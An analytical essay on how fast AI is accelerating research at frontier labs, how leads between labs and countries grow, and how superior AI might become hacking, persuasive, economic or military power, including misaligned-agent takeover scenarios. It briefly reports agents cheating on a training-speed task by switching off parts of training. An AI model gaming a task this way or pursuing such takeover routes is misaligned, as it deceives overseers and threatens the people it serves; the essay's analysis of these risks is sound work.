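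Even if the answers were accurate, they would only describe how much faster individuals worked. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more of them. But the extra experiments still need chips, and many of the skipped ideas were presumably less promising. Ten times as many experiments may therefore produce much less than ten times as many useful results.

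METR has been just as sceptical of staff surveys with the opposite result. In February 2026 Anthropic used one to argue that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR's review (2026) criticised the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could fully automate it.

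### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR's 80% figure is a subjective judgement, and Anthropic's staff disagreed on the share. The team thought other factors probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI became the main cause later. In interviews, staff described AI mostly as an assistant. It couldn't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself, although researchers saw "signs of life" that it might soon.

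One employee named hiring as probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. Anthropic could also have improved by spending more on experiments, data or other things that training compute doesn't include. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam reports a broader version of this argument by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano. They find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, but they don't determine how much of the rest came from AI.

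This doesn't directly contradict METR's finding about training compute, because a lab can spend far more on research without training larger models any sooner. But it makes the 80% harder to defend. If spending on staff and experiments explains half of the acceleration, AI can't explain 80% of it unless AI also made that spending worthwhile. This is realistic, because a company whose researchers can suddenly try many more ideas has a good reason to buy more chips to test them. Higher spending would then look like the cause of progress that the company couldn't have made without AI.

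Naam adds that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with the leading labs. A company that is behind can copy published methods and learn what is possible from its competitors' products. If Anthropic's growth before October 2025 was unusually slow, part of the acceleration would be a return to normal. But catching up can't explain continued fast growth once Anthropic is at the front, so the newest internal models in METR's data are the most informative.

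METR looked for obstacles that might stop inputs from growing quickly over the following 12 months and saw no evidence of significant ones in algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments. But its understanding changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, so it isn't confident about this conclusion. The finding is relevant to Whitfill and Wu's worry that AI researchers would have to wait for chips, but it covers only one year at one company, and only a level of automation at which people still do much of the work.

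### What Anthropic kept out of the report

Anthropic could remove any non-public information before METR published its report. METR submitted about 100 pages and states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and to say which conclusions depended on it. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions covered important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

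Readers therefore can't check the overall judgement of "about twice", which rests on more than AECI. Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger case than it could publish, and he may be right. But METR says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it, so seeing it might convince only some readers.

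Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other labs "a roadmap" for going faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but found it hard to say by how much. He promised to publish Anthropic's own analysis within weeks, including where the company stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling increasingly dangerous models.

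Anthropic's own analysis of the speed-up from AI gives some reason to want an outside check. In its public risk report of August, the company put the speed-up at less than 2x. Brinsa reports that the private version that METR read was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2x, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also considered a value above 2x plausible. METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private version implied a speed-up of 1.97x.

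METR concluded that the public version understates the acceleration, according to the Associated Press story that KSL published as *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless as a measurement, but it matters when a company's rules depend on whether a threshold has been crossed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

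The study's independence also had limits. Anthropic turned down a small number of METR's requests for data, and the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics. Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and it had a colleague review that person's work. It also acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement more than usual, and METR on Anthropic's cooperation, though this doesn't show that METR's estimate is wrong.

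### How often AI agents finish real tasks

OpenAI has published less about the overall pace of its research than METR has about Anthropic's, but much more about everyday use. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, released on 18 November, estimates how often coding agents completed researchers' tasks by themselves. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

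The averages combine tasks with very different success rates. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one, so a lab using them would still need its engineers. They succeeded in 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports success rates for broader categories from August to October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

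Naam estimated from OpenAI's data that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long. That figure includes an upward adjustment for failures caused by ambiguous requests, impossible tasks or faulty tools. He got about nine minutes from a similar chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini Argon model. Google's chart covers a single period, so it can't show whether the figure is rising.

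These are far below the time horizons that benchmarks suggest. Naam calculates that predictions from capability scores are 33 times too long for OpenAI's tasks and 41 times too long for Google's. Part of the difference comes from how people define a task's length. METR times skilled programmers who may not know the project, and someone who knows it well might be up to ten times faster. Even after a tenfold correction, the benchmark predictions would be three to four times too long.

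Real tasks also differ from benchmark tasks in ways that correcting for expertise would not remove. Benchmark tasks need clear instructions and answers a computer can grade, while a researcher may make a vague request and notice only later that the result is unusable. OpenAI's staff complained that agents produce "AI slop", low-quality work that needs close review. This supports Naam's view that benchmark horizons are a poor guide to how long an agent can work unsupervised inside a lab.

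The 80% threshold makes a large difference, though. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of tasks of two to four hours, so they probably reach a 50% success rate at around two or three hours, roughly ten times Naam's figure. A researcher who can check the result quickly may accept a 50% success rate, since a failed attempt wastes little time. For a job that nobody will check, such as changing a safety system, even 80% is far too low.

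Short horizons are therefore compatible with a substantial speed-up. A researcher can divide a week's work into small pieces, give most of them to agents and correct the failures. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once. METR heard a similar account at Anthropic, where AI helped people with research much more than it did research independently. Naam's figures count against forecasts in which AI soon works alone for months, but they don't measure how fast a company can go when people supervise the agents.

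Researchers' choices about which tasks to delegate can also affect the trend in success rates. OpenAI acknowledges that changes in those choices may account for part of the improvement. The success rate would rise without any change in the models if researchers learned to avoid tasks that agents handle badly, but it would understate the models' improvement if researchers began delegating harder tasks.

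### What the agents are worth to OpenAI's researchers

Spending measures how much researchers use agents, but not how much they gain from them. In October, the median researcher at OpenAI used about $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices, up from $1,500 in September, and the heaviest-using tenth each used at least $23,000 worth. Because the company doesn't pay its own list prices and the agents are free to its researchers, they could use them heavily even if the benefit were modest.

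OpenAI also asked research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team with 60% of its people and these agents gets as much done as the full team without them, the agents make each remaining person about 1.7 times as productive. This estimate may be too high, because a team that had to shrink would keep its best people, or too low, if the staff assumed they could still use slightly older agents. It is much closer to the twofold gain in METR's May survey than to the twelvefold gain in Anthropic's Slack polls.

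Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that in a smaller poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to having both a mid-career human engineer and a 2024 model. The result is impressive, but an extra engineer adds little to some teams, and OpenAI's researchers already have many good colleagues.

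Research ideas still came mainly from people. Researchers credited humans with every central idea they could name behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers working on pretraining, the main stage of training, described developing ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Infobae reports that one credited Codex with key insights, while another said his own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still attributed all the ideas to people. These are the recollections of a handful of employees, but they concern research taste, a skill that is decisive in several takeoff models and that task records hardly measure.

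### The automated intern and the automation index

OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had achieved its goal of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) defines this as a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher days. People still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to release a model. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

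The definition is less demanding than it sounds, because it doesn't state how often the system must succeed or how much help it may have. In October, a month after the announcement, OpenAI's agents completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks by themselves. The announcement can still be accurate if OpenAI counts the best-defined tasks and allows frequent human direction, but then the milestone is weak evidence of how close the company is to automated research.

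Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" while people supervise. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put this share at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. The company used its own models to rate the work, so the figure would be inflated if Claude tends to overrate itself.

Claude's share of the work also doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. The total effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if people would have finished the Claude-led tasks quickly anyway. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, who extrapolated the trend and projected that Claude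 would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly be near full automation by the end of that year. But two data points six months apart are weak evidence for the shape of the curve, and the work automated first is presumably the easiest.

METR tested what AI agents can achieve on their own in the NanoGPT project, a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It calculated an "expenditure horizon", the amount of spending beyond which an agent becomes more expensive than people for the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports values in the low thousands of dollars, compared with an estimated $250,000 of human effort on the project so far. One expert admired a clever optimisation by GPT-5.5 but regarded most of the other changes as adjusting settings. Some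 agents cheated, for instance by switching off parts of the training just before the finish. METR tested no model newer than Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's internal models of autumn 2026 may do much better.

OpenAI's own capability scores show a much smaller acceleration than Anthropic's. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the company's version of the Epoch index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which is 17% faster than the 14 points a year Epoch estimates since late 2024. Agent use per researcher, by contrast, grew 11-fold between May and October. The comparison may not capture a recent change, since most of the period came before agents were so widely used, and a better research method takes months to affect a finished model. If agents are speeding up OpenAI's research as much as its staff believe,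 its scores should start rising noticeably faster in 2027.

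## The size of a lab's private lead and when it widens

Faster research gives a lab power over others only if they fall behind. The lab's customers may be months behind its internal models while a rival has equally good ones. People who use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, are usually further behind than either the customers or the rival. Outsiders can measure the open-weight gap fairly well, but they can compare the leading labs only by their released models, and they rarely learn much about the internal ones.

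### Internal and released models

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks by itself. The partners used it to find and fix flaws before the public had access. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) claims that the model helped Firefox fix more security bugs in one month than it had in all of 2025. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the model's release.

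A restricted model can therefore affect the outside world before its public launch, and the lab decides who benefits. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure.

An internal model's lead in months is harder to estimate. In July, Anthropic finished training one of the three unreleased models in METR's study. If it was still internal when the study ended in late October, Anthropic had withheld it for about three months. Other labs also withhold systems. Epoch AI's data list Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, dated May 2026, as unreleased, though a specialised system like this is weak evidence about the company's best general model.

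A delay before release puts a lab's private models ahead of what the public can use, but it doesn't by itself put the lab ahead of its rivals. If every frontier lab waits three months, the delay gives none of them a lead over the others. A lab that tests its models quickly could have the best public model while a rival that tests more slowly has a better one it hasn't released.

### The leading labs

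Epoch AI counted how often a new model took first place on its capabilities index. GPT-4 held first place for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models led in turn, with a median time in first place of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led the longest of these, for 98 days.

This counts models rather than companies. OpenAI's o1 took over from OpenAI's o1-mini, which had led for 96 days, so the company was first for 194 days in a row. It may never have been 194 days ahead, though, because a company can stay first for a year with only a one-month lead if it keeps releasing slightly better models just before its rivals catch up.

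Epoch AI also counts any increase in score as a change of leader. According to ProPakistani, Claude Fable 5 took first place from GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160. At the recent rate of about 14 points a year, one point is less than four weeks of progress. It is also much smaller than Epoch's uncertainty range for GPT-5.5 Pro, which is nearly 12 points wide.

When GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were the newest models, FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026* described Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as "effectively tied" on model quality. FutureSearch still picked Anthropic to lead at the end of 2026, because it expected the lab with the best AI research feedback loop to win. Based on released models, the one-month lead in the three-company version of AI 2027 looks more realistic than the longer lead in the original story. The gaps between labs' internal models could be different,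 but nobody has published a comparison of them.

### Closed and open-weight models

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones between January and May 2026. Its earlier estimate, for 2023 to October 2025, was three months. Epoch treated an open model as having caught up unless the closed model was significantly better. When it required the open model to have a higher score, the lag was six months. The average difference in score was 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year, so the six-month figure is probably closer to what most people mean by a lag.

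The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the leading open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models at hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but in the simulated attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been the best closed model even when it was new.

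AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has only a few. But if the pattern is real, open models are further behind on long, autonomous tasks than on short ones, and the long tasks matter more for automating research.

Other estimates are similar. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research found a lag of 5.7 months in offensive hacking, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives four to eight months for AI in general. Epoch AI has also compared models by country instead of by licence, and found that Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

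All these figures measure the lag behind a closed model that the follower has already matched, so they don't show how long it will take to match today's best. For example, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculated that GLM-5.2 was only 3.4 months behind because it matched GPT-5.4's score of 51 on a different index, but Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60. AISI likewise warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

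Later tests suggest that they didn't do so quickly. AISI and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, was the best open-weight model yet at offensive hacking but far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking at 6 to 7 months. Epoch used different tests from AISI, so its estimate doesn't prove that the gap has widened again, but it is a reason not to assume the gap is still narrowing.

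Public benchmarks may also understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models* argues that they do so by almost a factor of two, because open models do worse on private tests. Some of this difference could arise because the companies that host open models for testers run them badly.

Models that lag far behind the frontier can still do harm. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update. Open models can also be much cheaper. AISI estimates that, at list prices, one run of its simulated attack costs $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, so an attacker using DeepSeek, the weaker model, could afford about 70 times as many attempts.

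### Why the same lead can become more valuable

Suppose a rival follows exactly the same path as the leader, but L months later. The leader's advantage is then whatever it has achieved in the last L months:

advantage = P(t) − P(t − L)

Here P is the leader's total progress and t is the present date. If progress is steady, the advantage stays constant. If progress speeds up, the advantage grows, because the leader has made more progress in the last L months. For example, if scores rise twice as fast, a three-month lead amounts to twice as many points, although the rival is still three months behind.

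In AI 2027's takeoff forecast, the stages between milestones have median lengths of four to five months. The next table shows how far a rival would have got when the leader reaches each milestone. Its figures were calculated from the median dates, and Kokotajlo and Lifland did not publish them. The fractions refer to calendar time.

| Leader reaches | Rival 1 month behind | Rival 3 months behind | Rival 6 months behind |
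|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR), July 2027 | Three-quarters of the way from superhuman coder (SC) to SAR | A quarter of the way from SC to SAR | Two months short of SC |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), November 2027 | Three-quarters of the way from SAR to SIAR | A quarter of the way from SAR to SIAR | Halfway from SC to SAR |
| Superintelligence (ASI), April 2028 | Four-fifths of the way from SIAR to ASI | Two-fifths of the way from SIAR to ASI | Three-quarters of the way from SAR to SIAR |

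A rival one month behind the leader is always close to the next milestone, while one six months behind is always more than a stage back. When the leader has a superintelligent AI researcher, its multiplier is 250 and the six-month rival's is between 5 and 25, so the leader progresses 10 to 50 times as fast. If each stage took two years instead, a six-month lead would be only a quarter of a stage, and the two companies would have fairly similar AI.

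All of this assumes that the rival speeds up as much as the leader did, only later. If the rival speeds up less, the lead in months grows. Suppose the leader's research is ten times as fast as normal, while a rival one month behind manages only twice the normal speed. Over the next six months, the leader makes 60 months of normal progress and the rival makes 12. The rival started 2 months of normal progress behind (one month at its doubled speed), so it is now 50 months of normal progress behind. Covering that distance would take it 25 months at its current speed, or five months if it could also reach ten times the normal speed.

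When progress accelerates, a lab's lead in capability grows, but its lead in months grows only if its rival can't accelerate as much. The measurements from late 2026 can't show whether the lead in months has started to grow. Anthropic's scores have accelerated more than OpenAI's, but the two companies used different indices and periods.

### What shrinks or preserves a lead

Theft is the fastest way to catch up, as when China steals Agent-2 in AI 2027. But the thief gets only one model, which would soon be out of date if the leading lab trained new ones as fast as Anthropic did in 2026.

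Distillation, training a model on the answers of a better one, is slower but doesn't require breaking into anything. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of doing this on a large scale and says that it and loopholes in chip export controls have kept them close to the American labs. It argues that stopping both might secure the United States and its allies a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with these labs and wants tighter controls, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Its forecast is also ambitious, because the largest gap Epoch has recorded between American and Chinese models since 2023 was 14 months.

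A rival can distil only a model that it can query, so a lab can prevent distillation of its best model by keeping it internal. Distillation may also transfer some skills better than others. The Decoder suggests this as an explanation for Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. The explanation would make sense if the closed models refused to demonstrate hacking, since the copier would have no answers to learn from.

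Ideas also spread when researchers publish papers or change jobs. FutureSearch thinks that OpenAI would lead on talent if not for a "massive talent exodus", and that Anthropic loses the fewest people. Researchers who leave can't legally take the weights, but they remember which experiments worked.

Faster research makes what rivals learn from a lab's former employees and published papers go out of date sooner. If a lab's research is ten times as fast as normal, someone who left three months ago has missed 30 months of normal progress, and a paper published three months after the work is just as far behind. Leaked secrets would therefore help rivals less, even if the lab did nothing to improve its secrecy. But a rival that is also accelerating could use a leaked idea sooner.

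Computing power can also preserve a lead, and Anthropic expects America's advantage in chips to become a lasting lead in AI. It cites an analysis that puts the AI computing power produced by Huawei, a Chinese company, at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Among American labs, however, more chips haven't always meant better models. FutureSearch ranked Anthropic last of five labs for computing power but first for model quality. A lab therefore seems able to overcome a modest disadvantage in chips with better research, but the ranking doesn't show that it could overcome one as large as China's.

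### RAND's model of leaders and followers

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, examines when a temporary lead in AI becomes lasting economic dominance. His model describes two competing economies, such as countries or alliances, and not two companies. It tracks up to four gaps between them:

- technology: how capable each economy's AI is
- deployment: how widely each economy uses AI
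- hardware: how many chips, data centres and power supplies it has for running AI
- capital: how many other productive assets it has, such as factories.

The leader starts with a head start that lasts between 3 and 24 months and then fades. After that, the technology gap x, the deployment gap z and the hardware gap h change each year as follows, where y is the income gap:

- change in x = λx·x + β·z
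- change in z = λz·z + ρ·x
- change in h = λh·h + μ·y

The three λ terms describe how each gap changes on its own. They are negative if the follower can copy and catch up. At −0.14, for example, a gap halves in about five years. The other terms describe how the gaps feed back on one another. Using AI more widely teaches the leader how to improve it (β), better AI spreads further through the economy (ρ), and a richer economy buys more hardware (μ). If the deployment gap exceeds the hardware gap, a further term shrinks it, because the leader can't run more AI than its hardware allows.

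Sytsma identifies three ways for the gaps to keep growing after the head start has gone:

1. Better AI speeds up AI research enough to make λx positive, so the technology gap feeds itself. This is an intelligence explosion.
2. There is enough hardware, and the feedback between technology and deployment outweighs the follower's catching up. The condition is βρ > λxλz. If both gaps would shrink at a rate of 0.2 a year by themselves, the right-hand side is 0.04. Feedback of 0.1 in each direction gives 0.01, so the follower catches up, but feedback of 0.3 gives 0.09, and the gaps grow.
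3. Hardware is scarce, but the leader spends its extra income on more of it, uses more AI and learns from that use. The condition is βμ > λx(λh + μ). A chip shortage can therefore slow the leader down and still make its position harder to challenge.

In Sytsma's 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values, the follower caught up only about a fifth of the time, regardless of how long the head start lasted. A longer head start mainly made the outcome more extreme. When investment adjusted quickly, the leader became 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years in 46% of runs with a three-month head start and 62% with a two-year one. The strength of the feedback therefore mattered more than the length of the head start.

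These percentages aren't probabilities, and Sytsma doesn't present them as a forecast. He drew λx evenly from a range of −0.3 to 0.5, so about five-eighths of the simulations included an intelligence explosion from the start. Of the simulations that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% included one. The top of the range depends on his assumption that a quarter of the leader's software speed-up would remain after imitation and leaks. If only an eighth remained, the top would be about 0.26.

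Dominance also takes much longer in this model than in AI 2027. Even with an intelligence explosion, the runs that reached a hundredfold gap took about ten years on average. In the runs where the gaps grew but stayed below a hundredfold, the leader was only about 30% richer on average after 20 years.

Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. He simulated a package of measures that restricted the leader's access to chips and slowed its research. The strongest version prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of cases without an intelligence explosion but in only 12% of cases with one. Acting earlier generally helped more. The model assumes that AI can replace any worker and always does what its owners want, so it leaves out cases where the leader loses control of its AI.

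The results can't be applied directly to a lab that is a few months ahead. Staff and ideas probably move more easily between American companies than between rival countries, which would close gaps faster. A company that is behind can also raise money from investors, so it doesn't need to match the leader's income to buy chips. A lab that keeps its best model internal gives up the revenue and the experience with customers that the second and third routes to dominance depend on, so it would have to rely almost entirely on AI-driven research to widen its lead.

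## Turning superior AI into political, economic and military power

A lab could be years ahead in AI research and still have no army, votes or factories. To gain power over events, its leaders, an allied government or the AI itself would have to change what other people do or take control of what they own. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* lists the abilities Bostrom imagined for this purpose, which include hacking software across the world, manipulating people, generating wealth and designing weapons that could defeat human armies. These correspond to four channels: computer intrusion, political influence, money and industry, and weapons and robots. Some channels work through things that already exist, such as computer networks and government departments, while others take much longer because they need new factories.

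### Computer intrusion

A government hacking team can attack only as many targets as it has experts for. An attacker with superior AI could run thousands of copies of it, each looking for flaws in different software. The attacker would still need a way into the target's network, and the computers there would have to control something important.

AISI measures this ability on cyber ranges, simulated networks that an AI agent attacks without human help. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports how seven models performed on the same 32-step attack on a company network that AISI used to compare open and closed models. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, released about 18 months later, completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million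 tokens improved results by up to 59%. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

If attempts were independent and nobody noticed the failures, an attacker with a 30% success rate would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. A real company might well notice the failures, but AISI's simulated network has no staff defending it, and models face no penalty for setting off alarms.

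Controlling a company's network also falls far short of controlling the company, let alone a country. In December 2015, hackers who had spent months inside Ukrainian electricity companies' networks cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Staff restored it within hours by operating the equipment manually. The NotPetya malware of 2017 did about $10 billion of damage worldwide, by the White House's estimate, but its creators gained no control over the companies or countries it hit.

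Damage alone can still cause a political crisis. An International Monetary Fund analysis, reproduced in DebateUS's *AI Daily*, warns that extreme losses from cyberattacks could leave financial firms short of funding, raise doubts about their solvency and disrupt wider markets. Defenders can use AI to find and fix flaws first, but hurried fixes also cause problems. In *AI #195*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes another rise in cyber incidents in November 2026. Most of the affected organisations denied being attacked, and some blamed rushed security updates that crashed their systems.

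An attacker whose AI was far better than the defenders' could probably break into many organisations within days or weeks. Keeping control would be harder, because the owners can disconnect machines, restore backups and go back to manual work. Ukraine's engineers could work manually because they still knew how to run the grid without the computers. An organisation that had handed most of its work to AI might not have that option.

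### Persuasion and political influence

An AI can have a separate conversation with everyone it can reach, remember what each person cares about and find relevant facts immediately. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026), a preprint from AISI and the University of Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donation result is more interesting because people can say they agree with an argument and then do nothing about it.

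An earlier study by Hackenburg's group, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), gives a better idea of how long the effects last. Nearly 77,000 people in the UK rated their agreement with a political statement, discussed it with one of 19 AI models, and then rated it again. A month later, about two-fifths of the change in opinion remained. The models were most persuasive when they packed their answers with factual claims, but these claims tended to be less accurate.

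These experiments measure the effect of one conversation on someone who agreed to it, usually with nobody arguing the other side. A general or a minister can refuse to talk, ask colleagues or consult a different AI. A threefold advantage can also be small in absolute terms. If a canvasser persuades 2 people in 100 to donate, an AI three times as good would persuade 6.

How quickly persuasion can change a decision depends on who has to agree. A president can sign an executive order the same day an adviser suggests it. A law needs a majority in the legislature, which usually takes months, and replacing an elected government can mean waiting years for the next election. Persuasion therefore works fastest where a few people can make a large decision on their own, as the Oversight Committee can in the AI 2027 scenario. No published experiment has tested whether AI can keep such a group's support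 for months while its members compare its advice with what actually happens.

### Money and industry

A lab can sell its AI's work, trade on what the AI discovers, or raise money from investors who expect it to do these things later. If a lab earned $100 billion a year and tripled its revenue annually, after two years it would earn about as much as the United States spends on its armed forces. Matching world economic output would take more than six years. Most of the revenue would go on chips, electricity and staff, and a company that could afford an army would still need permission to have one.

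Raising money from the public also makes secrecy harder. Anthropic first sold shares on the stock market in November 2026, according to Mowshowitz. A listed company must tell its investors about important risks, and they can sue if it misleads them.

A lab with enough money can get what is already for sale within weeks or months, for example by hiring lobbyists, renting data centres or buying a smaller company. Elon Musk's xAI installed 100,000 AI chips in an empty Memphis factory in 122 days in 2024. New chip production takes much longer. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC announced its first Arizona chip factory in May 2020 and started volume production there in late 2024. Better AI might shorten the design and planning, but building the factory, obtaining specialised machines and connecting to the grid would still take time.

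Wealth also depends more on other people's recognition than the other channels do. A bank balance is useful only while banks honour it, and a company owns a factory only while courts and police uphold its ownership. A rich lab could therefore gain a great deal of influence and still be unable to defy its own government.

### Weapons and robots

AI could design better weapons, coordinate more drones than human pilots could, and eventually do soldiers' jobs. Whoever controlled the AI would still need physical weapons, and could build new ones or take over those that armies already have.

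*A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) argues that seizing military power would be much harder than many AI safety researchers suggest, even by the seemingly faster route of taking over existing weapons. It quotes a scenario by AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra in which misaligned agents gain control of an AI company and the systems it builds next. The agents can then seize hard power if governments and militaries have come to depend on those systems. Today's armies don't depend on AI to that extent. People still load, refuel and repair most weapons, and they can refuse orders that make no sense.

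That could change, although armed forces usually adopt new equipment slowly. Lockheed Martin won the contract to develop the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the first American squadron was ready for combat in 2015. Software can arrive sooner, and Mowshowitz mentions a new partnership between OpenAI and NATO. But a partnership doesn't show that an army relies on a model, let alone that the model could turn the army's weapons against it. Steckler thinks poorly controlled military AI is already a serious danger well short of a takeover, and that national security officials are more likely to act on this danger than on dramatic scenarios.

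Building new weapons requires factories. Ukraine had almost no drone industry before Russia invaded in 2022, and its government says the country made more than two million drones in 2024. This shows how much a country can do in two years when its survival is at stake. But Ukraine bought many of the parts from existing Chinese factories, and a company secretly arming itself couldn't easily do the same.

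With robots, a hostile AI would also no longer need people to run its power stations. Astral Codex Ten's *How Could AI Kill All Humans?* treats this need as the main reason to doubt that an AI concerned with its own survival would kill everyone early.

Forecasters disagree about how soon robots could take over this work. Kokotajlo expects superintelligent systems to create a robot economy within months, as Rodriguez reports, by converting car factories in the way that governments did in wartime. Unskilled workers might do some of the building at first, with AI coaching them. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) sets out a longer sequence with three stages:

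1. AI directs human workers, which could increase physical output tenfold within a few years.
2. Robots replace the workers and build more robots. With current manufacturing technology, the whole system could copy itself about once a year.
3. Microscopic machines do the building. Forethought argues from biology, and from the way costs fall with experience, that these might eventually copy themselves in days or weeks.

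Going from a million robots to a billion takes about ten doublings. The next table shows how long that would take at different speeds.

| Time for the number of robots to double | Time to get from a million to a billion |
|---|---|
| 3 years | 30 years |
| 1 year | 10 years |
| 1 year at first, then 20% less each time | 4.5 years |
| 1 month | 10 months |

Forethought's yearly figure therefore implies up to a decade of growth after robots can build robots, unless the doublings get shorter. That is plausible, since AI would keep improving the robots and the factories. But every supplier would have to expand at the same rate, and one shortage could slow the whole process.

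The wartime comparison also suggests years rather than months. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber factory in the spring of 1941, completed its first bomber there in the autumn of 1942 and reached a rate of about one an hour in 1944. Ford had an experienced workforce, government money and an aircraft that another company had already designed. A superintelligence could avoid many of Ford's mistakes, but to cut three years to a few months it would also have to get factories built and tools and parts delivered much faster.

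### Christiano's case for a rapid takeover

Christiano argued in 2018 that AI would transform the economy gradually enough to give plenty of warning. He is now much more worried. In September 2026 he warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported. That month he announced he was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. He gave the fullest version of his argument in November in the Hinton Lectures, three public talks in Toronto.

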